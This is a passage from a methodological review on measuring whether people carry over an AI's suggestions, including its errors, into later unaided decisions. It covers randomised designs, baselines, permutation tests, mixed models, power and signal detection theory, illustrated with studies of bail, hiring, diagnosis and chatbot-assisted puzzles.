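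Asking players for a first choice may therefore be part of the reason they rarely switched in the slot-machine game. It can't be the only reason, because Glickman and Sharot also asked for a first answer and saw far more switching. Pandya and colleagues describe asking for a first choice only in games with an algorithm, so the question may also explain some of the difference between assisted and unassisted play.

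*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) has the same flaw. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person stated a preference beforehand, while the control group made only a final decision. The study found that neither kind of advice changed how people divided the money, but stating a preference beforehand could have anchored them to it and hidden an effect.

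A control group that also chooses twice, with nothing shown in between, would remove this difference. Researchers could measure the effect of asking for a first choice by asking for one on only a random half of the turns.

People should also have a reason to make their first choice carefully. In the slot-machine game, only the final choice earned points, so players could name any machine first without affecting their score. Kovach and colleagues paid participants according to one randomly selected estimate, which was equally likely to come from before or after the AI's recommendation, so participants had equal reason to take care over both.

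### A modern version of the experiment

A better slot-machine experiment could use two machines, A and B, with identical odds. On each turn, the player makes a first choice, the AI suggests a machine picked by a virtual coin toss, and the player makes a final choice. The game then shows what both machines would have paid, so following a suggestion gives the player no extra information.

The test is whether the player's next first choice matches the previous suggestion. Without any influence, the two will match half the time on average, even if the player strongly prefers one machine, because the coin toss is unrelated to that preference. The test therefore needs no simulated baseline. With 52 players and 30 turns each, it would have 1,508 comparisons and a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a rise from 50 to 55 per cent would be easy to detect.

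People may also repeat a choice out of habit, so a player who followed the last suggestion could name the same machine again simply because they chose it before. To avoid this, the game could show the suggestion on some random turns but move on before the player makes a final choice. Any influence the suggestion had on the next turn would then come from seeing it rather than acting on it.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes a precedent for random suggestions, a 2023 experiment by Callaway and colleagues. People chose between baskets of prizes, and some trials began by suggesting a basket at random. But each suggestion also revealed part of the basket's contents, so it gave people information as well as a recommendation.

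To find out how long one suggestion lasts, researchers could leave some turns without any. This would make the experiment a micro-randomised trial, which *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines as one that repeatedly randomises each person, often hundreds or thousands of times. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) provides a suitable measure for yes-or-no outcomes. Applied to first choices, it becomes:

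effect after k turns = ln(P₁ / P₀)

P₁ is the probability that the player names A first, k turns after the AI suggested A, with no suggestions in between. P₀ is the same probability when the AI also made no suggestion on that earlier turn. If P₁ is 60 per cent and P₀ is 50 per cent, the effect is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. If the effect falls to zero by the second turn, that fits decision biasing better than a lasting change in value.

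*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes a delayed effect that averages over whatever treatments follow. In the game, this would measure how much one suggestion affects later decisions when other suggestions continue in the intervening turns. That is closer to everyday use, but it is less informative about how long the suggestion's influence would last by itself.

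Neither measure captures influence that builds up over many suggestions, because the player has seen earlier suggestions in both conditions. A test for this could have the AI favour A for a random half of the players and B for the rest. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) made a similar comparison with 400 South Korean employees, who chose a pension portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and then revised their choice. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37 per cent of the gap between the recommendations. Each person revised only one portfolio, so this measures how far people followed advice immediately after receiving it. If people made repeated decisions, a growing gap between the two groups' choices before each new recommendation would show delayed influence.

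*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested language models on a two-option version of the slot-machine game. It proposes that future research compare how biased and randomised advisers affect people.

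## Ruling out chance and existing skill

People who never saw an AI's advice would still agree with much of it. Researchers often report an agreement fraction, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as how often people agree with the AI's advice. This fraction includes agreement that would have occurred without the advice, so researchers have to subtract that baseline before counting any of the rest as carry-over.

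### Where baseline agreement comes from

Some agreement between a person and an AI is luck. A person who guesses among four options will match the AI a quarter of the time. Chance agreement is higher when both favour the same option. If a person and an AI each choose option A over option B in 80 per cent of cases, for unrelated reasons, they will agree in 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). People and AI systems also agree when both have the skill to get the answer right.

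Chance and existing skill can together produce a high rate of agreement, as the Dane County bail trial shows. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the risk score's recommendations for either cash bail or release without a deposit. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision still matched it 69.9 per cent of the time. The judge chose release in 75 per cent of these cases and the score recommended it in 64 per cent, so unrelated decisions would have matched about 57 per cent of the time. The other 13 points probably reflect shared information, since the judge's decision and the score both took account of the person's criminal record. When the judge saw the recommendation, agreement rose to 75.5 per cent, an increase of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0.

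Researchers sometimes correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, gives as:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is about 0.30 for the judge's decisions without the recommendation. It corrects for luck and shared preferences but not for shared knowledge, so a positive kappa is not evidence of influence.

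### Hidden suggestions and a control group

A better remedy is to compare how often the exposed and control groups match what the AI would have suggested. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) is an early example of scoring people against suggestions they weren't shown. The researchers asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Participants saw an image-recognition model's answers for only some sets of questions.

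| Task | Matched the AI when its answer was hidden | Matched when shown | Matched its wrong answers when hidden | Matched its wrong answers when shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 50.7% | 84.4% | 42% | 78% |
| Crowds | 50.4% | 77.5% | 29% | 65% |

The rise from 50.7 to 84.4 per cent measures immediate following, because the answers were on the screen when people chose.

Baseline agreement with the AI was close to 50 per cent in both tasks, although people working alone were right 59 per cent of the time about animals and 72 per cent about crowds. This is because the researchers had chosen questions so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time on a two-option task will match 72 per cent of the AI's right answers and 28 per cent of its wrong ones, which averages 50 per cent. If the AI had been right on 90 per cent of the questions, the baselines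 would have been about 58 per cent for animals and 68 per cent for crowds. Investigators therefore have to measure the baseline for each task and AI instead of assuming it is 50 per cent.

To see how this works for carry-over, suppose that people answer 20 new items after losing the AI. Each item has four options, and the AI's hidden suggestions are right on 14 items and wrong on six. These are the average numbers of matches:

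| | AI right (14 items) | AI wrong (6 items) | All 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 12.6 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Control group | 12.1 | 0.9 | 13 |
| Uniform guessing | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The exposed group has ten more matches than guessing would produce. The control group, which saw no suggestions, also has eight more than guessing, so carry-over accounts for two of the exposed group's ten extra matches.

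### A pre-test

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but in a small study one group may happen to contain more people who already think like the AI. An investigator can check for this by giving everyone similar items before the exposure, again without help, and scoring the answers against hidden suggestions. The analysis then adjusts for the earlier score:

later matches = a + b × earlier matches + c × exposed

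"Exposed" is 1 for the exposed group and 0 for the control group, and c is the estimated carry-over. Suppose the exposed group averaged 13.5 matches on the pre-test, the control group averaged 13.0, and b is 0.6. The exposed group's 0.5-match lead on the pre-test then accounts for 0.3 of the 2-item difference, so the estimated carry-over is 1.7 items.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated daily conversations with language models, used this kind of adjustment for outcomes measured before and after the study. The pre-test can be short. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) adjusted for individual skill using scores on two baseline puzzles.

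Adjusting for pre-test scores also makes the estimate more precise. If pre-test and later scores correlate at 0.6, the adjustment removes 36 per cent of the variance between people, so 64 participants provide about as much precision as 100 without a pre-test. The control group is still necessary because practice and regression to the mean can change scores between the two tests.

### The AI's wrong answers

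In the worked example, 1.5 of the 2 extra matches are on the six items where the AI was wrong. Skill can't explain these, because a more skilled person would match the AI's wrong answers less often. Guessing can't explain them either, because someone guessing at random would match only 1.5 of the six, and the exposed group matched 2.4. The other 0.5 is on items where the AI was right, and could come from either copying or better judgement.

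The baseline for the exposed group's 2.4 matches is the control group's 0.9. A baseline of zero would overstate the effect, because people make some of the same mistakes without ever having seen the AI. A baseline of 1.5, the number expected from guessing, would understate it, because the control group knows many of the right answers and so matches less often than guessers would.

People can make many of the same errors as an AI without copying it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people made two-option judgements, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person gave the AI's wrong answer 53 per cent of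 the time. A test can reduce this overlap by planting an error that people rarely make on their own.

### Randomising which option the AI suggests

An investigator can rule out people's existing preferences as an explanation by randomising what the AI suggests, as in the proposed slot-machine experiment. If half the exposed group sees suggestions that favour A and the other half sees suggestions that favour B, a general preference for A cannot explain a difference between the two halves.

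Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, used this method in a hiring experiment with 528 people. In each round, participants read five résumés and chose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one of the two groups.

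Participants worked without AI in the first of four rounds. In the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI with no racial bias, a moderate bias or a severe one. The researchers randomly varied whether the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status or reversed them. For high-status jobs, people working without the AI favoured White candidates an estimated 49 per cent of the time. With a severely biased AI, they did so 90 per cent of the time when it favoured White candidates and 9 per cent when it favoured non-White candidates.

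The round without AI always came first, so a comparison with the 49 per cent could include effects of practice or fatigue. The 81-point gap between the two biased versions avoids this problem because participants saw both versions at the same stage of the experiment. The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. This could remove rounds from careless participants who ignored the AI but not from those who followed it. The exclusions may therefore have enlarged the gap slightly, but they are very unlikely to account for most of it.

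Wilson and colleagues measured immediate following, because people could see the recommendations while they chose. Adding a final round without AI would test for carry-over. If 55 per cent of people then favoured White candidates after using one version of the AI and 43 per cent after using the other, the 12-point gap would be evidence of carry-over. Finding out whether one or both versions had influenced people would still require a control group.

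Random suggestions work less well for tasks with right answers, because an AI that picks among four options at random is wrong three-quarters of the time and people may stop paying attention. Instead, the AI can give everyone the right answer on most items and randomise only its errors. For example, on one kind of case, half the exposed group sees wrong option B and the other half sees wrong option C. If the suggestions have no lasting effect, the two halves should later choose B equally often, even if B is a mistake people often make unaided.

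### The re-randomisation test

Even with a good baseline, the 2-item difference could have arisen by chance when the investigator divided people into groups. A re-randomisation test calculates how often the assignment alone would produce a difference this large.

*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) traces the idea to an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone who could not taste the difference would have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly.

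The same reasoning works for people. Suppose that four exposed people match 14, 15, 15 and 16 hidden suggestions out of 20, and four control participants match 12, 13, 13 and 14. The test has six steps:

1. Calculate the observed difference between the group averages, which is 15 − 13 = 2.
2. Assume that the suggestions had no effect on anybody's later choices. Each person would then have had the same score in either group.
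3. Keep the scores fixed and assign the people to groups again, using the original procedure.
4. Calculate the difference between the new groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible assignment, or for a large random sample of them.
6. Find the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. This is the p-value.

Only two of the 70 possible assignments give a difference of 2 or more, the original and the one that swaps the two people who scored 14, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. A two-sided test also counts the two assignments in which the control group is ahead by 2, which raises the p-value to 0.057.

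With 50 people in each group, there are too many possible assignments to check, so investigators use a random sample. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend this formula:

p = (number of reassignments with a difference at least as large as the observed one + 1) / (number of reassignments + 1)

If 49 of 9,999 reassignments give a difference of at least 2, p is (49 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.005. The added 1 counts the original assignment, which is also one of the possible assignments. Without it, p could be zero, which would wrongly imply that chance could not have produced the result.

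In the third step, the investigator has to reassign people rather than individual answers, because the experiment assigned people. If it assigned hospital wards, the test should reassign wards. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes this version, in which each reassignment labels a different set of clusters as treated.

*Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (2025) points out that the test examines only the hypothesis that the treatment affected nobody. Exposure could make some people copy the AI and others avoid it, which would spread out the scores without changing the average. If the groups also differ in size, a test based on the raw difference can too often find an average effect that doesn't exist. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that a suitable test statistic can fix this in large samples. For two groups, the investigator can divide each difference by a standard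 error that allows for unequal spreads.

### Differences between people and between items

A statistical model can estimate the size of the effect while allowing for differences between people and between items. A common choice is a logistic mixed model:

log odds of a match = a + c × exposed + person effect + item effect

The odds are the probability of a match divided by the probability of no match, and c is the effect of exposure on the logarithm of the odds. The person effect accounts for people who tend to agree with the AI anyway, and the item effect accounts for items on which almost everyone agrees with it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance with classification, used models with both effects.

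Item effects matter because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about more than the items they used. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes a hypothetical brain-imaging study in which the brain responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". This result does not establish that the brain responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Similarly, if the exposed group copies the AI on six images, one unusually confusing image may account for most of the result.

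The model above still assumes that exposure has the same effect on every item. If it doesn't, the investigator should let c vary between items. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* reports simulations in which ignoring this variation raised the false positive rate to about 20–50 per cent in the worst cases, compared with the usual target of 5 per cent.

A study with too few items gives an imprecise estimate however many people take part. If the true effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average effect is at least 8 points with six items (20/√6) and at least 4 points with 24.

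### How much information repeated answers contain

One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so 20 answers from one person contain less information than one answer from each of 20 people. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of an estimate. Anglin, who writes about several texts by the same author, gives the standard approximation:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

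B is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If 100 people answer 20 items each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9. Their 2,000 answers give about as much information as 690 independent ones (2,000/2.9).

Doubling the number of people would raise the equivalent number of independent answers to about 1,380, but doubling the number of answers per person would raise it only to about 820. These 100 people could never provide the equivalent of more than 1,000 independent answers, however many items they answered.

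In the worked example, the exposed group matches the AI on 75 per cent of items and the control group on 65 per cent. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of this 10-point difference is about 3.5 points. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 2.0 points and make the result look much more certain than it is.

The effective sample size also depends on which answers the investigator analyses. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. In a test for carry-over, people's answers to the items the AI got wrong may contain much less information than the full set, because some people copy the AI's errors consistently and others hardly at all. The spread of error rates in Vicente and Matute's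 second tissue-sample experiment implies a correlation of nearly 0.6 between one person's answers to the planted-error samples.

If the correlation is also 0.6 on the six wrong items in the worked example, the 600 answers to them give about as much information as 150 independent answers. Even so, the 25-point difference between the groups (40 against 15 per cent) is about 3.6 times its standard error.

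### Planning the analysis in advance

Researchers can measure carry-over by counting matches with the AI's suggestions on all items or only on those the AI got wrong, and they can test people after an hour or a week. Someone who tries every option and reports the best result is more likely to find an effect by chance. With eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is 34 per cent.

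Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. For carry-over, the plan should name one main outcome and when it will be measured. It should also state which version of the AI supplies the hidden suggestions, which participants the analysis will exclude, and whether the test is one-sided. In the eight-person example, that last choice determines whether the p-value falls below 0.05. The plan also needs to say what happens if a statistical model fails to run. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment in which people answered questions with a language model's help, preregistered a mixed model with person and item effects, conditions for switching to a simpler model, and further checks.

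If a study has several main outcomes, the investigator can correct the p-values with Holm's method, as Wilson and colleagues did for their comparisons between conditions. With eight outcomes, the investigator multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next smallest by seven and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. If the two smallest p-values are 0.004 and 0.03, the first becomes 0.032 and remains significant, but the second becomes 0.21 and does not.

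### What a null result means

A result that is not statistically significant may mean only that the study was too small. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose the true carry-over is 1 item out of 20 instead of 2. The study with 100 people and a correlation of 0.1 would have power of about 29 per cent, so it would usually miss the effect. It would need about 400 people to reach 80 per cent.

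Studies with low power can miss a real effect, as research on unconscious learning shows. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing, in which people find a target faster when the objects around it appear in a familiar arrangement. Researchers often concluded that participants were unaware of the repetition because a test of awareness gave a non-significant result. *Regressive research* reports that the average power of these tests was about 0.2. When Vadillo and colleagues pooled 67 experiments that had each found no significant awareness, they found a small but clear awareness effect of 0.16 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.22).

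An investigator who finds no significant carry-over should therefore report the range of effects the data do not rule out. If the 100-person study found a difference of zero, its 95 per cent interval would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points, or 1.4 items either way. That would be good evidence against a carry-over of 2 items, but it would not rule out a carry-over of 1 item.

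## Telling copied answers from better judgement

People who agree with an AI more often after working with it may have become better at the task, or they may have picked up its pattern of answers, including its mistakes. Agreement can also rise when people get worse through lack of practice, because some of their extra errors will match the AI's.

### How each outcome shows up

Suppose people answer 100 equally hard yes-or-no cases without help. The AI's suggestions, which they don't see, are right on 80 cases and wrong on 20. These numbers are invented.

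| Group | Correct where the AI is right | Correct where the AI is wrong | Correct overall | On kinds of case the AI never classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 75% | 75% | 75% | Baseline |
| Learned the task | 85% | 85% | 85% | More correct answers |
| Lost practice | 65% | 65% | 65% | More errors, in no consistent direction |
| Copied the AI | 85% | 45% | 77% | A lean towards the AI's answer |

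The people who copied the AI score higher overall than the control group, although they now err on more than half of the cases the AI got wrong. An investigator who looked only at total accuracy would conclude that the AI had taught them something.

Lost practice and copying both make people less accurate on cases the AI gets wrong, but only lost practice also makes them less accurate on equally hard cases the AI gets right. If the AI fails mainly on hard cases, people who are out of practice will too, and will seem to have copied it. The test therefore needs some cases that the AI got right and that are as hard as the ones it got wrong, such as the 60/40 samples in the medical students' experiment.

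The lean in the last column appears only if people have learned a rule or a new threshold from the AI, not if they merely remember its answers to particular cases.

### A copied error alongside a small gain

The outcomes can also occur together, as may have happened with the medical students Vicente and colleagues studied. After losing the AI, the exposed group was 25 percentage points less accurate than the control group on the 40/60 samples, but about 2 points more accurate on the rest.

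Which effect has more influence on the total score depends on the mix of cases. Five of the 20 unaided samples with a correct answer were 40/60 samples, so the exposed students' total accuracy was about 5 points lower than the control group's. If fewer than about 7 per cent of the samples had been 40/60, the exposed students would have scored higher overall. An AI that is wrong only about a rare condition could therefore raise its users' average accuracy while making them worse at recognising that condition.

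The students' own ratings also point to copying rather than lost practice. After the task, they rated how far they had followed the AI's recommendations. The more they reported following them, the more errors they tended to make on 40/60 samples after the AI was removed (rank correlation 0.63). General carelessness would not obviously produce that relationship.

### Measuring discrimination and response criterion

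When a task has two possible answers, people can improve on some cases and get worse on others just by becoming more willing to give one of them. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell the cases apart.

The theory assumes that each case gives a person an impression of some strength, such as how diseased an image looks. Positive cases give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. The person answers "positive" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Two percentages describe the results:

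- The hit rate, H, is the share of positive cases that the person calls positive.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of negative cases that the person calls positive.

From these, an investigator can calculate discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the response criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(85%) is 1.04. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the average positive case and the average negative case, so a person with a d′ of zero cannot tell positive cases from negative ones. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the person is more inclined to answer "positive" than "negative".

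Suppose a clinician's hit rate rises from 70 to 85 per cent after she has worked with an AI, while her false-alarm rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct if all cases are positive | Correct if half are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 0.52 + 0.52 ≈ 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| After | 85% | 50% | 1.04 − 0 = 1.04 | −0.52 | 85% | 67.5% |

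Her ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones has hardly changed. She has lowered her threshold by about half a standard deviation, so she now catches more of the sick patients but also diagnoses more of the healthy ones as sick. Her accuracy would rise by 15 points on a test of only positive cases, fall by 20 points on a test of only negative cases, and fall by 2.5 points on an even mixture. If her false alarms had stayed at 30 per cent, the same rise in hits would have increased d′ to 1.56, which would be a real improvement.

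Learning the task raises d′, and losing practice lowers it. If people have copied only a general readiness to answer "positive", c falls and d′ stays the same. If the AI's suggestions caused this shift, it is still carry-over, because people's choices have moved towards the AI's, but their judgement hasn't improved.

When people may have learned a wrong rule about one feature, it is better to calculate d′ and the criterion separately for each type of case. For example, a clinician who has learned to call grainy images positive will have a lower criterion for grainy images and an unchanged one for sharp images. If an investigator combined the two types, d′ could appear to fall, and the investigator could mistake this for lost practice.

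### Difficulties with the calculation

A single person's d′ is imprecise. For someone with a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, a test with 50 positive and 50 negative cases gives a standard error of about 0.26. The formulas also fail for people who make no errors of one kind, because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of positive and negative cases, before calculating the rates.

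Combining everyone's answers before calculating d′ can make discrimination appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose half a group keeps a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, while the other half lowers its threshold and its rates rise to 95 and 72 per cent. Each person's d′ is still about 1.05, but the group's average rates, 82.5 and 51 per cent, give a d′ of only 0.91. Researchers should therefore estimate d′ for each person and then average, or use a statistical model that lets the threshold differ between people.

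This problem affects any attempt to check Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' suggestion that the medical students had only shifted their threshold. The control group put 1 per cent of the 40/60 samples and 39 per cent of the half-and-half samples in the category the AI had wrongly favoured. The exposed group put 26 and 76 per cent there. On the z scale, the distance between the two kinds of sample is about 2.0 in the control group and 1.3 in the exposed group, as if the exposed students had become worse at telling the two kinds apart.

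However, a change of threshold in some of the students would produce the same figures. If about two-thirds of them shifted their threshold by 2 standard deviations and the rest did not change, the exposed group would put 26 per cent of the 40/60 samples and 76 per cent of the half-and-half samples in the AI's category. The share of students and the size of the shift were chosen to match those two percentages, so the close fit is not strong evidence that this happened. It does show that the averages give no good reason to think that anyone's discrimination had fallen.

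The colour that indicated the disease varied between students, so the AI's error was a false "positive" for some and a false "negative" for others. Shifts in the criterion, c, would therefore largely cancel out in an ordinary average across all the students. The investigator has to measure each student's criterion in the direction of the AI's error.

Finally, the formulas assume that impressions of positive and negative cases vary by the same amount. If they don't, moving the threshold can change d′ by itself. Asking people to rate each case, say from 0 to 100, avoids relying on one threshold. The investigator can then calculate how often a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. A d′ of 1.05 corresponds to a figure of about 77 per cent. This figure doesn't change if people lower their threshold for a diagnosis, as long as they still rate the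 cases in the same order.

### When every test case is positive

*The Role of AI Output in Diagnostic Knowledge Acquisition* (Cabitza and Vicente, 2026) shows how important it is to include negative cases. In the study, 289 medical students did a simulated diagnostic task, 221 of them with an AI. Of those 221, 70 saw only the AI's advice, 94 also saw how confident it was, and 57 learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. The students then diagnosed 70 cases without help. The correct diagnosis depended on criteria they knew in 40 of these cases and on a hidden criterion in the other 30.

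| Unaided cases | Advice only | Advice and confidence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden criterion (30) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Known criteria (40) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All cases (70) | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

Cabitza and Vicente interpret the higher score on the hidden-criterion cases as a transfer of knowledge. In their view, feedback helped students work out the hidden criterion, which they kept using after the AI was removed.

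In October 2026, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the students' individual results. They found the same advantage for feedback, which beat advice alone by 7.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.5 to 15.1) and advice with confidence by 9.6 points (3.1 to 16.1). But the correct answer to all 30 hidden-criterion cases was "positive", so accuracy on them is only a hit rate. A student could have raised it by diagnosing the disease more readily when just one of the known criteria was present, without noticing the hidden one.

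Such a change need not have been large. Suppose students who received only advice would have wrongly diagnosed 20 per cent of similar-looking negative cases. If the feedback group was equally good at telling positive cases from negative ones, and its whole advantage came from a lower threshold for diagnosis, it would have wrongly diagnosed about 26 per cent.

The other results fit this interpretation but don't establish it. Compared with students who received only advice, the feedback group got about 2.3 more hidden-criterion cases right and 1.6 more known-criterion cases wrong, so its overall accuracy was almost the same. A lower threshold would cause a trade-off like this by adding false alarms. But the errors on known-criterion cases could also have been missed diagnoses, and the published averages combine the two. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues conclude only that the students' later behaviour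 depended on the kind of support they received.

The remedy would be to add negative cases that differ from the hidden-criterion cases only in that criterion. If the feedback group diagnosed more of the positive cases but no more of the added negative cases, it would have learned to use the criterion.

Even that would not show that the AI's advice had taught them, because students in the feedback group also found out the correct answers and could have learned from those instead. The researchers also assigned students to groups by month of birth instead of at random. This is probably harmless, but a causal conclusion depends on birth month being unrelated to diagnostic performance.

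### Learning from an AI that is always right

Some experiments avoid the problem of a shifting threshold by asking people to choose between two items. A general readiness to answer "positive" cannot help people decide which of two meals contains more fat.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used questions of this kind to study incidental learning, learning that happens as a by-product of doing something else. Each question depended on one fact about nutrition, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three different questions. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

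Across three experiments, the researchers compared different kinds of help from a simulated AI, the "Meal Assistant", with two conditions without AI. In one, people found out only whether their answer was correct, and earlier research had shown that people learn almost nothing from this. In the other, they also read a short explanation afterwards.

| Experiment | What the AI provided | Participants | Better decisions with the AI? | Learning? |
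|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recommendation and an explanation | 251 | Yes | No |
| 2 | The same, after the person's first choice | 268 | Yes | No |
| 3 | An explanation without a recommendation | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who receive a recommendation can act on it without thinking about the explanation, while those who receive only the explanation have to work out the answer themselves. This makes the result of Experiment 2 surprising, because participants in that experiment had already thought about the question before the AI answered it. Making a first choice apparently did not lead them to study the explanation that followed.

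These experiments provide evidence about learning but can't detect copied errors, because the Meal Assistant's recommendations were always correct. The researchers had told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. A participant who had absorbed its answers would have given the same responses as one who had learned about nutrition. In Experiment 3, the AI made no suggestion, so participants learned from information rather than from a suggested answer.

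### Worse performance without a copied error

The fraction-solving experiment was the first of three randomised trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In all three, people performed worse after losing an AI chatbot that had the correct solution to every problem. The researchers removed the chatbot without warning after 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading-comprehension problems, and then tested everyone on three more. The last column is the share of attempted problems that people solved, calculated from the averages for solving and skipping.

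| Trial | People analysed | Solved (AI / control) | Skipped (AI / control) | Solved, of those attempted (AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, Experiment 1 | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, Experiment 2 | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

Experiment 2 is the better of the two fractions experiments because it corrected the flawed screening in Experiment 1. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points in Experiment 1 to 6 in Experiment 2, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

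Skipping does not explain the whole decline, because the AI groups also solved a smaller share of the problems they attempted. People tend to skip the problems they find hardest, so extra skipping should have raised that share. The AI groups may have done worse because they had practised less. The control groups had worked through the earlier problems themselves, and in the fraction trials they had also seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. The AI groups may therefore have only missed a chance to improve, rather than lost skill they had at the start.

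The way people used the chatbot supports this explanation. In Experiment 2, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and these people later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference could reflect their motivation. The study also paid everyone the same regardless of their answers and tested them immediately, so it gives little basis for predicting how they would perform a week later on work that mattered to them.

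A second study, Li, Bianchi and colleagues' *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), found no clear loss or gain. Participants played the final stage of Othello, a game in which players try to fill a 64-square board with discs of their own colour. A group of 111 could consult a chatbot with access to the best next move, and a group of 100 played without it. Everyone then played two related puzzles alone.

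With the chatbot available, its users finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for the other group. In the puzzles without it, they averaged only 0.25 discs more (95 per cent interval −0.58 to 1.09). The interval excludes a lasting benefit close to the size of the immediate one. The puzzles had different best opening moves, so repeating the chatbot's earlier answer would not have helped.

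The Othello results may differ from those of the fraction trials because the Othello groups differed less in how much they practised alone. Othello players used the chatbot for one puzzle, so the group without it had only one more puzzle of independent practice. In the fraction trials, the control group had solved or attempted 11 or 12 extra problems alone.

Li and colleagues also examined what people wrote to the chatbot. Players who often asked it for the next move did better while they had it (correlation 0.38) and worse afterwards (−0.22). Players who often explained their own thinking did no better with the chatbot but better afterwards (0.36). Those who explained their thinking in at least 40 per cent of their messages ended the unaided puzzles with 1.8 more discs than people who never had the chatbot.

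The researchers did not assign anyone to explain their thinking, so people who naturally study the board more closely may have written more about it. Adjusting for skill measured before the chatbot became available made little difference to the association. But those measures hardly predicted later performance even among people who had no chatbot, so the adjustment could have missed differences in ability.

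People's impressions were a poor guide to whether they had learned. After the unaided puzzles, the chatbot group rated its success higher than the other group did (2.95 versus 2.51 on a seven-point scale), although the two had performed about equally well.

### Evidence on skill from schools and clinics

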